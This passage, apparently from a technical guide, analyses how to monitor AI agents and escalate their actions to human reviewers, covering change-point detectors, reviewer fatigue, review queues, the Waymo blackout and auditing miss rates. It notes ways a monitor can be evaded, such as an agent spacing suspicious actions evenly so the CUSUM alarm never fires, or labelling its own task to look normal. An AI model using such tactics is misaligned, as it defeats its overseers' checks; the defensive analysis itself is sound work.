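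The guarantee doesn't require the agent's actions to be independent. The chance of a suspicious action can depend on everything the agent did before, as long as it stays at or below 5% while the agent's behaviour is normal. A CUSUM version uses only the most successful series of bets instead of adding them all up. Shin and colleagues recommend the version that adds them up when the designer can't calculate a tighter threshold, because with the same threshold it never raises the alarm later than the CUSUM version.

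One demonstration of the method uses the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team whose results improved after LeBron James returned in 2014. The detector was designed to raise an alarm if the team's average points margin rose from −1 or lower to above +1, and it did so in early 2015. The method required only the assumption that no margin was larger than 80 points.

An e-detector can also monitor for changes of several sizes at once, because the average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector. A company could split each dollar equally among bets designed for rises to 10%, 20% and 50%. The 20% bet would then have to grow three times as large to trigger the alarm by itself, which adds about 8 actions to the delay.

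The guarantee fails if suspicious actions sometimes cluster in the agent's normal behaviour. If a harmless mistake temporarily raises the chance of another suspicious action to 30%, the gambler makes money even though the agent's behaviour hasn't permanently changed.

### Errors that come in clusters

Yan and colleagues study periods when an agent performs badly. In one coding session they describe, an agent tried to open a script at the wrong path, although an earlier search had shown where it was. Later it reported that a setup step was missing, although it had inspected code that contained the step. An agent can use its own incorrect output in later steps, so one error may lead to another.

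They represent this with a *Hawkes model*, in which the error rate has a constant part plus a contribution from each past error that fades with time:

$$\text{error rate at time } t = \mu + \sum_{\text{past errors } i} \phi(t - t_i)$$

If each error directly causes half an error on average, one original error leads to half an error, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of two including the original. In the full model, false beliefs about the project and invalid actions are separate kinds of error, and each can cause the other.

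The earlier finding that past errors help predict later ones came from models of this kind. One test used 78 held-out coding sessions from the AgentLogs collection. These sessions contained 52 errors, and including the error history improved the log-likelihood of the error times by 10.0 (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6). On ODCV-Bench, the benchmark of conflicting objectives and constraints, the gain was 4.2 per 1,000 decisions (interval 1.9 to 7.0). The gains don't prove that one error caused the next, since a hard stretch of work would also produce errors close together.

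After a cluster of errors, unlike after a lasting change, the risk falls again by itself, so the supervisor must also decide when to hand control back. Yan and colleagues trained a policy for this in a simulated project. The policy tracks past errors through filters that fade at 20 different speeds, and it sets how urgently to switch between human and AI control and how carefully the human should check the work. Each policy's score combines project quality with penalties for operation, checking, risk and handovers, and higher is better.

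| Policy | Score when the AI starts in control | Score when the human starts in control |
|---|---|---|
| Trained policy with fading memory | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Trained policy without it | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| AI in control throughout | −98.1 | n/a |
| Human in control throughout | n/a | −96.0 |
| Approximate best with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |

The trained policy came close to the full-information benchmark when it had a memory of when errors happened. Without that memory, it did worse than never handing over control in runs that started with a human in charge. In an example run, the policy with memory became more inclined to take control from the AI after errors. During quiet periods under human control, it checked less and became more inclined to hand control back to the AI.

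The share of time the human should be in control depended heavily on the simulation's assumptions. When the AI started in control, the human's share was 46% in the main simulation, 0.9% if errors were half as contagious, and 74% if they were 1.5 times as contagious. Raising the human's fixed cost from 75% to 125% of its standard value cut the share from 76% to 14%. With a higher cost for each handover, whichever side started in control kept it for longer.

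A company couldn't copy these percentages, because the simulation assumes that the supervisor learns of each error immediately and that checking makes further errors less likely. The policy also controls only the rate of switching, not the exact moment, so it can't serve as an emergency stop. For a real escalation trigger, errors close together still justify consulting a human, and a long enough period without errors justifies returning control, even if nobody has identified a permanent change.

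### Tests of change detectors

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested a CUSUM (cumulative sum) monitor on 2,823 recorded runs of real agents. The monitor learns from healthy runs to predict measurements of the agent's next step, such as the tool it calls and the wording of its output. Prediction errors larger than usual raise the sum.

Dubey compared the CUSUM monitor with a simpler detector that evaluates each step separately. When a run continued for at least nine steps after the failure began, the monitor's detection rate was 40 percentage points higher. When at most three steps remained, the difference was 9 points. On AFTraj-2K, a collection from another project, 61% of the failures ended within three steps of their start, and neither detector detected any of those. Another 7% lasted nine steps or more. The monitor detected about half of these longer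 failures, but only 4.8% of all failures.

Where a direct check was possible, it did better than the monitor. A program that recalculated the agent's stated totals from the results the agent had received caught 60% of failures and raised no false alarms on 63 healthy runs. The monitor caught 54% and raised false alarms on 17% of healthy runs. An alarm doesn't have to go straight to a person. When Dubey returned flagged runs to their last fact-gathering step and let the agent continue, 45% of the failures recovered, compared with 16% when the agent simply tried again.

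De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues got much longer warnings in a second simulation, which compared two monitors of a group of agents. Each action belonged to one of eight categories, one of them prohibited. One monitor counted prohibited actions, and the other measured how far the overall mix of actions had moved from the expected mix. With both set to raise false alarms in at most 5% of normal runs, the second monitor warned a median of 65 steps before the violation, compared with 12 for the first.

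The simulation's design favours the monitor that tracks the whole mix of actions. In every run with drift, the mix of permitted actions shifts for 70 steps before prohibited actions start to increase, so a monitor that tracks only prohibited actions has nothing to detect until then. de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that monitoring the whole mix can give an earlier warning when the mix shifts first. Neither monitor would have much time to warn of an agent that went straight to the prohibited action.

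*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* also shows the trade-off between delay and false alarms. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) changed the goal of a simulated game after two agents had practised it for 20,000 rounds. Their most sensitive detector detected the change after 104 rounds on average but had raised 298 alarms before it. Another took 251 rounds and had raised 11 alarms. A third had raised none but missed the change in two of three runs. These small game-playing agents were still learning, so their behaviour was also changing before the goal changed.

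### A single act and a slow drift

A change detector is unsuitable for preventing a single catastrophic act. With a threshold of ln 1,000, the CUSUM in the example can't raise an alarm before the fifth suspicious action, which is too late if the first deletes the production database. The cost formula supports this conclusion, because the threshold falls as the damage per action rises and reaches zero at about $28,000, so the agent must then consult a human on every action. Triggers that check single actions have to cover such cases.

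Small changes can take a long time to detect. Each clean action subtracts 0.17 from the sum, which can cancel out a modest rise in suspicious actions. The sum in the example was designed to detect a rise to 20%, and it grows on average only if more than 11% of actions are suspicious. If the share rises to 10%, the alarm depends on a chance run of suspicious actions, which takes about 350 actions on average. At 7%, it takes more than 2,000. *Many Steps into One* (2026) points out a flaw in an earlier proof that the delay in this situation is infinite.

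The detection delay can be infinite if the suspicious actions are evenly spaced. If an agent takes exactly one suspicious action in every ten, the sum rises to 1.39 and the nine clean actions bring it back to zero. This cycle repeats forever, although the agent is behaving suspiciously twice as often as before. An agent that knew the rule could do this deliberately. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) includes such attackers in the threat model for a system that monitors groups of agents. In simulations with deliberately disruptive agents, that system detected violations after a median of 71 steps, and a quarter of the delays were longer than 177 steps.

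A second sum designed for smaller rises would catch the evenly spaced actions but would raise more false alarms. With a design rate of 10%, a suspicious action adds 0.69 and a clean one subtracts 0.05, so each cycle of ten actions raises the sum by about 0.2. It would reach 6.9 after roughly 330 actions.

Slow decline can also distort the baseline. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that models' performance started falling from the first turn of a conversation, so the period meant to define normal behaviour already included the decline. Even with this decline removed, CUSUM rules developed on GPT-4o-mini caught only 6 of 18 deliberately introduced changes in Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 in Gemma 3 12B.

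Dubey found the same difficulty with false alarms. When the monitor was trained on one model and used on another, it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs and ranked failed runs above healthy ones barely more often than chance. Retraining it on the new model's healthy runs largely solved the problem, so a company that changes its agent's underlying model should expect to collect a new baseline before it relies on the alarm. A monitor may need retraining even if the system hasn't changed. In *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), which uses synthetic medical data, CUSUM's errors depended far more on which simulated group of patients it was monitoring than on the disease.

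### When the task has changed instead

Suppose an agent has been adjusting page layouts, and the user then asks it to move customer records into a new database. The agent starts altering tables and running scripts, and the classifier flags 20% of its actions as suspicious, up from 5%. The CUSUM will probably raise an alarm within about 50 actions, even though the agent is doing what the user asked.

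The change could also be in the classifier. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) propose a CUSUM of how often doctors disagree with an AI model that grades medical notes. They warn that growing disagreement might come from the grading model, the system that writes the notes or a different mix of patients. Part of their remedy is to have the grader rescore a fixed set of old cases. If the scores have changed, the grader has changed. For a coding agent, a company could rerun the classifier on a fixed set of recorded actions after every update.

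The monitor can allow for the task by comparing the agent with what is normal for that kind of work. Hospitals make a similar adjustment when they monitor surgeons whose patients differ in risk. Suppose 20% of actions in normal database migrations are suspicious, and the company wants to detect a rise to 50%. A suspicious action then adds $\ln(50/20) = 0.92$ to the sum instead of 1.39, and a clean one subtracts 0.47 instead of 0.17. When the agent moves between tasks, the monitor can keep the same running sum and change only the scores.

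The monitor has to take the task label from the user's request. If agents could label their own work, an agent that had moved from page layouts to the customer database could call this a migration, and the monitor would treat its suspicious actions as normal. When it isn't clear from the request which task the agent is doing, the alarm is useful even if the agent has done nothing wrong, because the reviewer can say whether the user wanted the new work.

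## How well and how fast people answer

Whatever triggers a consultation, a person still has to recognise the danger and answer in time. Many of the calculations so far assumed a reviewer who catches 90% of dangerous actions and replies at once, but real people have performed much worse when measured.

### What 1,053 testers approved

The 13.6% catch rate used earlier comes from a study Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and they answered permission prompts while working on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured.

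Testers rejected only 143 of 1,053 commands. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers rejected just 6 that the classifier allowed.

These counts also show what would happen if a company combined the classifier with human review. If a person reviewed everything the classifier allowed, they would see 116 dangerous commands and stop 6 of them, raising the total caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the classifier only flagged commands and the person made the final decision, only the 137 commands (13%) that both objected to would be stopped, so the company would lose most of the classifier's protection. The 13% figure is probably too low, since a prompt with a warning on it should get more attention than the testers' prompts did.

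The testers also caught fewer of the dangerous commands as their sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. If a question costs $2 and a dangerous action could cause a $10,000 loss, the agent should ask a reviewer who is early in a session about any action with more than a 1 in 850 chance of being dangerous. After 50 or more prompts, that threshold rises to 1 in 250.

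The study has several weaknesses. The testers weren't working on their own code, and a developer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier stopped in the study, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the results in an article announcing that the product would become the default.

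None of this is likely to close a gap of 75 percentage points. Still, the 13.6% figure is more useful as a reason not to assume 90% than as a constant in a formula.

Anthropic also had a model regrade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

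### Commands and plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This is weak evidence that many of them click without reading, though Anthropic interprets it that way. If 0.2% of requests are dangerous, a reviewer who read every request and rejected only the dangerous ones would approve 99.8%. A planted command is a much better test because the right answer is known.

When Claude presents a plan, though, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for single permissions. A plan bundles many decisions together, which could account for the whole difference. If a user had a 3% chance of objecting to each step, independently of the others, they would object to at least one step in 39% of 16-step plans. People may well also think harder about plans, and rejecting one wastes little work because the agent hasn't carried it out yet.

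Even so, it is often better to ask about a plan than about a single permission. An answer that is "no" 39% of the time carries about 0.96 bits of information, five times the 0.19 bits calculated earlier for a single permission. A user who can't read a database command can still judge a plan such as "copy the customer records to a new table, then delete the old one".

Approval of a plan doesn't cover everything the agent does afterwards. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its actions. If the plan reads "tidy up the database", the agent could delete half the database and arguably still be following the plan. A company could ask a person to approve the plan, have an automatic check compare each command with it, and ask the person again when a command goes beyond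 it.

Users who get too many questions also switch them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode, where users cannot catch a dangerous command at a prompt.

### Why people miss rare dangers

Mitchell and colleagues attribute approval fatigue to several causes. The person overseeing an agent is usually trying to do their own work at the same time. The agent produces material faster than anyone can read it, and people tend to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong (*automation bias*). Mitchell and colleagues also argue that relying on agents erodes the skills people need to check them. Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar "irony of automation" in 1983, in which operators become less prepared to take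 over as the machine does more. The paper by Mitchell and colleagues is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation.

Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions. Another likely cause is that dangerous requests are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching for an object are more likely to miss it when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts a simulated baggage-screening task in which people's miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target was cut from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too.

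People are even more likely to miss very rare objects. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

If the agent in the running example asked about every action, 0.2% of its requests would be dangerous, close to the lowest rate in the game. With the trigger from the first example, about 15% would be. Cutting false alarms may therefore help the reviewer twice, by reducing the number of requests and making dangerous ones less surprising. This assumes that results from searching pictures also apply to reading commands, which none of these studies tested.

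The players' attention also depended on how often each item appeared. A reviewer who sees a dangerous deletion every week could still miss a leaked password that appears only once a year.

Several obvious remedies for the low-prevalence effect don't work well. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list earlier attempts that failed to remove it, such as making people wait before they could answer, filming them, and showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and attribute most misses to mind wandering (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). Disabling the "approve" button for five seconds may therefore achieve little, because a reviewer's mind can also wander during the delay.

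Some misses happen because people press the usual button too soon, out of habit. A delay after the answer seems more promising for these misses than a delay before it. The agent could wait a few seconds after each approval before acting, so that the reviewer can take the approval back.

In one experiment that Becker and colleagues review, the prevalence effect disappeared when people had to pick the item that most resembled the target instead of answering "present" or "absent". It came back when they then had to decide whether the item they had picked was a real target. A reviewer might do better at picking the most worrying of ten held actions than at answering ten separate prompts. Someone else, or a slower automatic check, would then have to decide on that action.

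Becker and colleagues' remedy was to add targets. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Half of the students also saw 50 extra displays mixed in among the 250 ordinary ones. Each extra display contained a T, which the computer pointed out after the student answered. These students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with no significant rise in false alarms. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared in the extra displays.

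Airport security does something similar by projecting fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags. A company could mix harmless imitations of dangerous requests into the reviewer's queue, but it would have to imitate every kind of danger it cared about. At Becker and colleagues' proportions, the imitations would add a fifth to the reviewer's load, so 12 requests a day would become 14 or 15. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also found that inserting test cases like these didn't improve detection over having two people screen each image.

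### Tuning the trigger to the reviewer

A trigger that looks best by itself may not be best once a person has to answer it. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed this problem for factories, cockpits and power-plant control rooms, where a machine raises an alarm and a person decides what to do. Designers usually set the alarm's threshold to give the best balance between its own misses and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting doesn't give the best results for the machine and the person together, because the threshold also affects the person's workload and therefore how they respond.

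Suppose a reviewer catches 17% of the dangerous actions among the first 50 requests of the day and 5% after that. Both figures are Anthropic's, but the sharp drop between them is invented. The agent again takes 1,000 actions a day, 2 of them dangerous.

| Trigger | Requests a day | Dangerous actions the reviewer sees | Dangerous actions stopped | Stopped if the reviewer never tired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
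| Catches 80%, flags 1% of harmless actions | 12 | 1.6 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Catches 95%, flags 10% of harmless actions | 102 | 1.9 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Asks about everything | 1,000 | 2 | 0.11 | 0.34 |

The second trigger misses fewer dangerous actions than the first when judged alone, but it stops fewer with this reviewer. The last column shows that fatigue accounts for the entire reversal, because a reviewer who stayed at 17% all day would stop more dangerous actions as requests increased. Splitting the 102 requests between two fresh reviewers would also bring the second trigger back to about 0.32.

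All of these results are poor, since at least 1.66 of the 2 dangerous actions still go ahead. With such a reviewer, the company would do better to block everything the first trigger flags without asking anyone. That would stop 1.6 dangerous actions a day, but would also block about 10 harmless ones.

The simulation by Turan described earlier shows the same pattern. With a capacity of 25 reviews, 42% of the dangerous actions got through at the safest rate of asking, and 57% got through when the agent asked about everything. The corresponding figures were 56% and 69% with a capacity of 10, and 22% and 39% with a capacity of 50.

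The fatigue curve is an assumption, and even at its lowest point the simulated reviewer catches 20% of dangerous actions, more than Anthropic's testers caught when fresh. The percentages therefore can't be used to estimate how much danger would get past real people. The peak below full escalation is more believable, because it appears whenever attention falls steeply enough as requests pile up. A high volume of requests is also a security weakness, because a harmful request is easier to get past a tired reviewer.

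### A reviewer's time as a queue

Reviewers also run out of time. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a proposed design for controlling agents while they run, treats consultations as a queue. Suppose that requests arrive at random, at an average of $\lambda$ an hour, and that one reviewer can handle an average of $\mu$ an hour, with some requests taking longer than others. Under the standard assumptions, the average wait before the reviewer starts on a request is

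$$W = \frac{\lambda}{\mu(\mu - \lambda)}$$

If a request takes two minutes on average, $\mu$ is 30.

| Requests an hour | Share of the time the reviewer is busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 24 | 80% | 8 minutes |
| 28.5 | 95% | 38 minutes |
| 29.7 | 99% | 3 hours 18 minutes |
| 30 or more | 100% | grows without limit |

Increasing the load from 24 to 28.5 requests an hour (19%) makes the wait almost five times as long. A busy reviewer has little spare time to catch up after several requests arrive close together.

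The agent in the running example sends about 12 requests in an eight-hour day, or 1.5 an hour. One reviewer could serve 16 such agents with an average wait of 8 minutes, and 19 with a wait of 38 minutes. With 20, the reviewer would never catch up. A company that added agents one at a time might not notice a problem until it added the last few.

At 28.5 requests an hour, adding a second reviewer to the same queue cuts the average wait from 38 minutes to about 35 seconds. If each reviewer instead handled half of the agents, the wait would be nearly two minutes, because one reviewer could be idle while the other had a backlog. Sending each request to a particular specialist has the same drawback, though a better answer may justify the longer wait.

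The formula covers only the reviewer's time. Someone serving 19 agents would read 228 requests a day, and Anthropic's testers were down to about 5% after 50 requests, so the reviewer's attention would fail long before they ran out of time.

The formula also assumes that requests are independent. Suppose a reviewer who normally gets 24 requests an hour receives 60 in one hour because a shared service has failed. They handle 30, leaving a backlog of 30, so the last agent in the queue waits an hour. Once requests return to 24 an hour, the reviewer can reduce the backlog by only 6 an hour, so clearing it takes another five hours.

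### When nobody answers in time

Besanson proposes giving each consultation a deadline and refusing the action if nobody has answered by then. In one example, an agent must get a manager's approval for any purchase order of €50,000 or more. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the order lapses. Letting unanswered orders go ahead would remove the protection when reviewers were busiest.

The deadline for a human's answer comes from the *reversibility window*, Besanson's term for how long an action can be undone without growing costs. If the average wait is longer than that, the company can hire more reviewers, make the agent ask earlier or ban the action.

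Comparing the deadline with the average wait is too lenient, however. At 24 requests an hour the average wait is 8 minutes, which seems to fit within ten. But waits vary a lot, and the chance that a request waits longer than $t$ hours is

$$\frac{\lambda}{\mu}\,e^{-(\mu-\lambda)t}$$

For a ten-minute limit, this share is 29%, rising to 74% at 28.5 requests an hour. These figures assume that expired requests stay in the queue, and they would be lower if the system removed them. Even so, many purchase orders would lapse unread.

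This kind of refusal involves no judgment about the action, so the agent should be able to tell it from a reviewer's "no". Otherwise it might abandon a good purchase. But if it asks again, it adds to the queue that caused the refusal.

Refusal by default also works only if doing nothing is safe. An agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database may leave the records locked, so nobody can place an order until a person replies. Asking earlier during the move doesn't help if nobody answers, so the agent should ask before it starts or have a way to return the database to a usable state without permission.

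Designers of driverless cars call such a state a *minimal risk condition*, which typically means pulling over to the side of the road. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven companies, found that several design their cars to do this if the cars can't reach a remote worker in time. The report points out that a car may need help to get to the side of the road. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests that a car that just pauses in a traffic lane to wait for help should have a lower automation rating than one that keeps driving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition.

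### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, designs its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it can cross, and it stays stopped until the worker answers.

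Waymo's first account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day. But the blackout caused a "concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation, and the answers fell behind. According to Waymo's filing to California's regulator (Waymo, 2026), some lights were out from noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. Requests rose well above normal at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

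According to the filing, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. The total includes stops caused by congestion and other drivers, so it isn't a count of late answers.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another delayed a public transport vehicle by 41 minutes. Most of the trouble continued after the suspension, and the largest number of reports came between 6 pm and 8 pm.

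Emergency dispatchers trying to get blocked streets cleared called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent most of those calls on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. After a public hearing in March 2026, the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reported that Waymo blamed the surge in requests for both the slow hotline and the slow answers to cars. SFCTA also reported that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand.

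The backlog doesn't explain every incident. A Waymo car was already in the way when firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm, more than two hours before the surge.

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. A simple queue calculation supports his view. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, as of February 2026. If all 829 cars had asked for help at once, with all 70 workers free and each answer taking a minute, the last car would have waited about 12 minutes. The same staff could be ample on an ordinary day, when cars need help at different times.

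Waymo puts its median one-way network delay at 150 to 250 milliseconds, a tiny part of any wait measured in minutes.

The order in which people answer requests also matters. Smith noticed that some of the stopped cars were blocking others, and suggests that Waymo may have had to free particular cars first. Answering a car at the back of a jam doesn't help until the one at the front has moved. Smith also speculates that poor sorting of requests can make delays spiral beyond what a shortage of workers would cause, but Waymo hasn't confirmed that this happened.

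Waymo explained that it had set up the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. Waymo had not adjusted them enough as its fleet grew. A consultation rule can become unworkable as a fleet grows, even if the rule and the cars stay the same.

Waymo has since added an internal alert that goes off when requests about dark lights suddenly increase, so that staff can react sooner. Staff can now also mark a region as blacked out. Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, told the March hearing that cars informed of such an outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). SFCTA adds that Waymo now sorts operational problems by priority and has given its hotline staff more training.

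The regional marking replaces hundreds of identical questions with one decision. Software agents could use the same method. If a login service fails and 200 agents each ask whether they may skip the login check, a reviewer who spends two minutes on each question would need six hours and forty minutes to answer them all. A system that detected the common cause could send the reviewer a single question instead.

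Outsiders can't easily tell how much Waymo's changes have helped. The company declined to say at the hearing how long its stopped cars had blocked traffic, and all seven companies that Senator Markey's office questioned refused to disclose how often their cars send requests for help.

When many cars or agents reuse a reviewer's answer, they also repeat any mistake in it. Senator Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus whose stop sign was out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. That information went to only one car. Before a company gives an answer to a whole fleet, it should have a second person check it and set a time when the cars or agents must ask again.

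## Setting and testing a threshold when danger is rare

In the running example, we assume the trigger misses 10% of dangerous actions. A company with a real trigger has to measure its miss rate, which is hard because dangerous actions are rare and people mostly look at the ones the trigger caught.

### What the review queue leaves out

On an average day, the trigger sends the reviewer about 12 requests, of which 1.8 are dangerous. From these the company can work out how often the trigger is right when it fires, but not whether any of the other 988 actions were dangerous. If the agent were taking 20 dangerous actions a day instead of 2, and the trigger still caught 1.8 of them, the reviewer would see the same queue even though the miss rate would be 91%. Some misses, such as a deleted production database, come to light without review, but a leaked password might go unnoticed for months.

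Statisticians call this the problem of *selective labels*, in which earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone learns. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have returned for trial. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard corrections for biased samples often fail here. These corrections typically give extra weight to labelled cases that resemble the unlabelled ones, but if a trigger never flags edits to project files, no labelled edits exist to be weighted.

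### Random audits

The remedy is to pick some unflagged actions at random and have a person label them. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on two assumptions to get exact estimates from selective labels. Roughly, every kind of case must have some chance of getting a label, and among cases with the same recorded facts, that chance must not depend on what the label would be. A random draw satisfies both assumptions. A program outside the agent should make the draw so the agent can't predict which actions a person will check.

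Suppose the company audits 1% of unflagged actions, or about 10 a day. Each miss it finds then represents about 100 misses among all unflagged actions. Each review needs more care than a consultation but doesn't hold up the agent, so suppose it takes two minutes and costs $4, for a total of $40 a day. Only about 1 in 4,900 unflagged actions is dangerous, so the audits would find about one miss every 500 days, at a cost of about $20,000.

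With a two-stage classifier like Anthropic's, the company can find misses faster by auditing actions that the first stage flagged and the second cleared. On the 52 real dangerous actions that Anthropic tested, the first stage alone missed 6.6% and the two together missed 17%, so about three-fifths of the misses were in this group. Only about 8% of harmless actions fall into it. In the running example, auditing ten actions a day from this group would find a miss about every 39 days, compared with every 290 days if the ten were drawn from everything the classifier allowed.

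The company still has to audit a few of the remaining actions, or it will know nothing about them. It then weights each miss by the inverse of the group's sampling rate. If it checks 1 in 8 of the cleared actions and 1 in 1,000 of the rest, a miss in the first group counts as 8 and a miss in the second as 1,000. Finding a single miss in the second group would add 1,000 to the estimated total, so checking fewer of those actions reduces the work but makes the estimate for that group much noisier.

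The estimate also depends on how often the auditors recognize danger. If they caught only 13.6% of it, as the testers in Anthropic's study did, the estimate would be about a seventh of the true figure. But auditors have an advantage over someone answering a prompt because they can see what the action did. The company can measure their catch rate by mixing in actions it already knows are dangerous.

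### What a few cases can show

Nine misses in 52 cases is a miss rate of 17%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. At 2 dangerous actions a day, that range corresponds to between about 70 and 220 misses a year.

The interval accounts only for random sampling error. Anthropic collected the 52 cases from sessions where an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed. If the classifier tends to miss the same actions people miss, its true miss rate is higher than 17%, and collecting more cases in the same way wouldn't reveal this.

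A test with no misses doesn't show that the miss rate is zero. If the true rate is $m$, the chance of catching all of $n$ independent dangerous cases is $(1-m)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test can't rule out with 95% confidence:

$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A perfect score on 52 cases would therefore show only that the miss rate is below about 6%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 cases, and more if the trigger misses any:

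| Misses in the test | Dangerous cases needed to show a rate below 1% | Actions to label if 0.2% are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | about 150,000 |
| 1 | 473 | about 237,000 |
| 2 | 628 | about 314,000 |

The last column applies if the company finds its dangerous cases by labelling actions at random. At thirty seconds each, 150,000 labels would take 1,250 hours and cost $150,000. Few companies would pay that to test one version of a trigger, especially if the agent's model might change before they finished.

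Smaller audits can still be useful, for example to estimate how many of the 713 requests that Auto-review approved in the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues were dangerous. If a person checked 300 of them at random and found none dangerous, the 713 would probably include no more than about 7 dangerous requests.

### Made-up test cases

The usual way around the shortage is to invent dangerous cases. A language model can write a thousand in an afternoon, enough for a narrow confidence interval, but that interval applies only to cases like the invented ones. Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7% of its 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, with an interval of about 4% to 7%, entirely below the 9% to 30% interval from the real cases. The two sets contain different kinds of danger, so the gap doesn't prove that invented cases are easier to catch, but it shows that a company with only the synthetic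 figure could be far too confident about how well its classifier catches other dangers.

Invented test cases can be unrealistic. A model asked to write a dangerous action may well write one that looks dangerous, whereas most of the real misses that Anthropic examined depended on whether something the user had said amounted to consent. To reproduce that kind of miss, a test case needs a believable conversation leading up to the action. Invented cases can also be too similar. If 300 cases are variations on ten ideas, the $3/n$ rule doesn't apply, because a trigger that catches one version will probably catch the others.

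The share of dangerous cases is also artificial. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used prompt-injection benchmarks in which attacks affected about 85–94% of the fields that specify where an action goes, such as an email's recipient. Any figure that combines attacked and ordinary fields would be very different in a deployment where attacks are rare.

A more realistic method is to take a real session and change one fact, such as whether the user approved the deletion or whether the repository is public. The two versions test whether the trigger responds to the fact that matters. Misses found in audits also make good test cases. But once developers have tuned the trigger to catch a case, catching it is no longer evidence that the trigger will catch new ones, so they need to set aside some cases that they never use for tuning.

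### When reviewers disagree about danger

All these counts assume that people agree on which actions are dangerous. The usual measure of agreement is *kappa*, which corrects for the agreement that would happen by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Kappa measures how much two reviewers agree, corrected for chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The correction matters a lot when danger is rare. Suppose two reviewers label the same 1,000 actions and each lists 2 as dangerous, but only one action is on both lists. They agree on 998 actions, or 99.8%. If each had picked 2 at random, they would still have agreed on about 99.6%, so kappa is only about 0.5.

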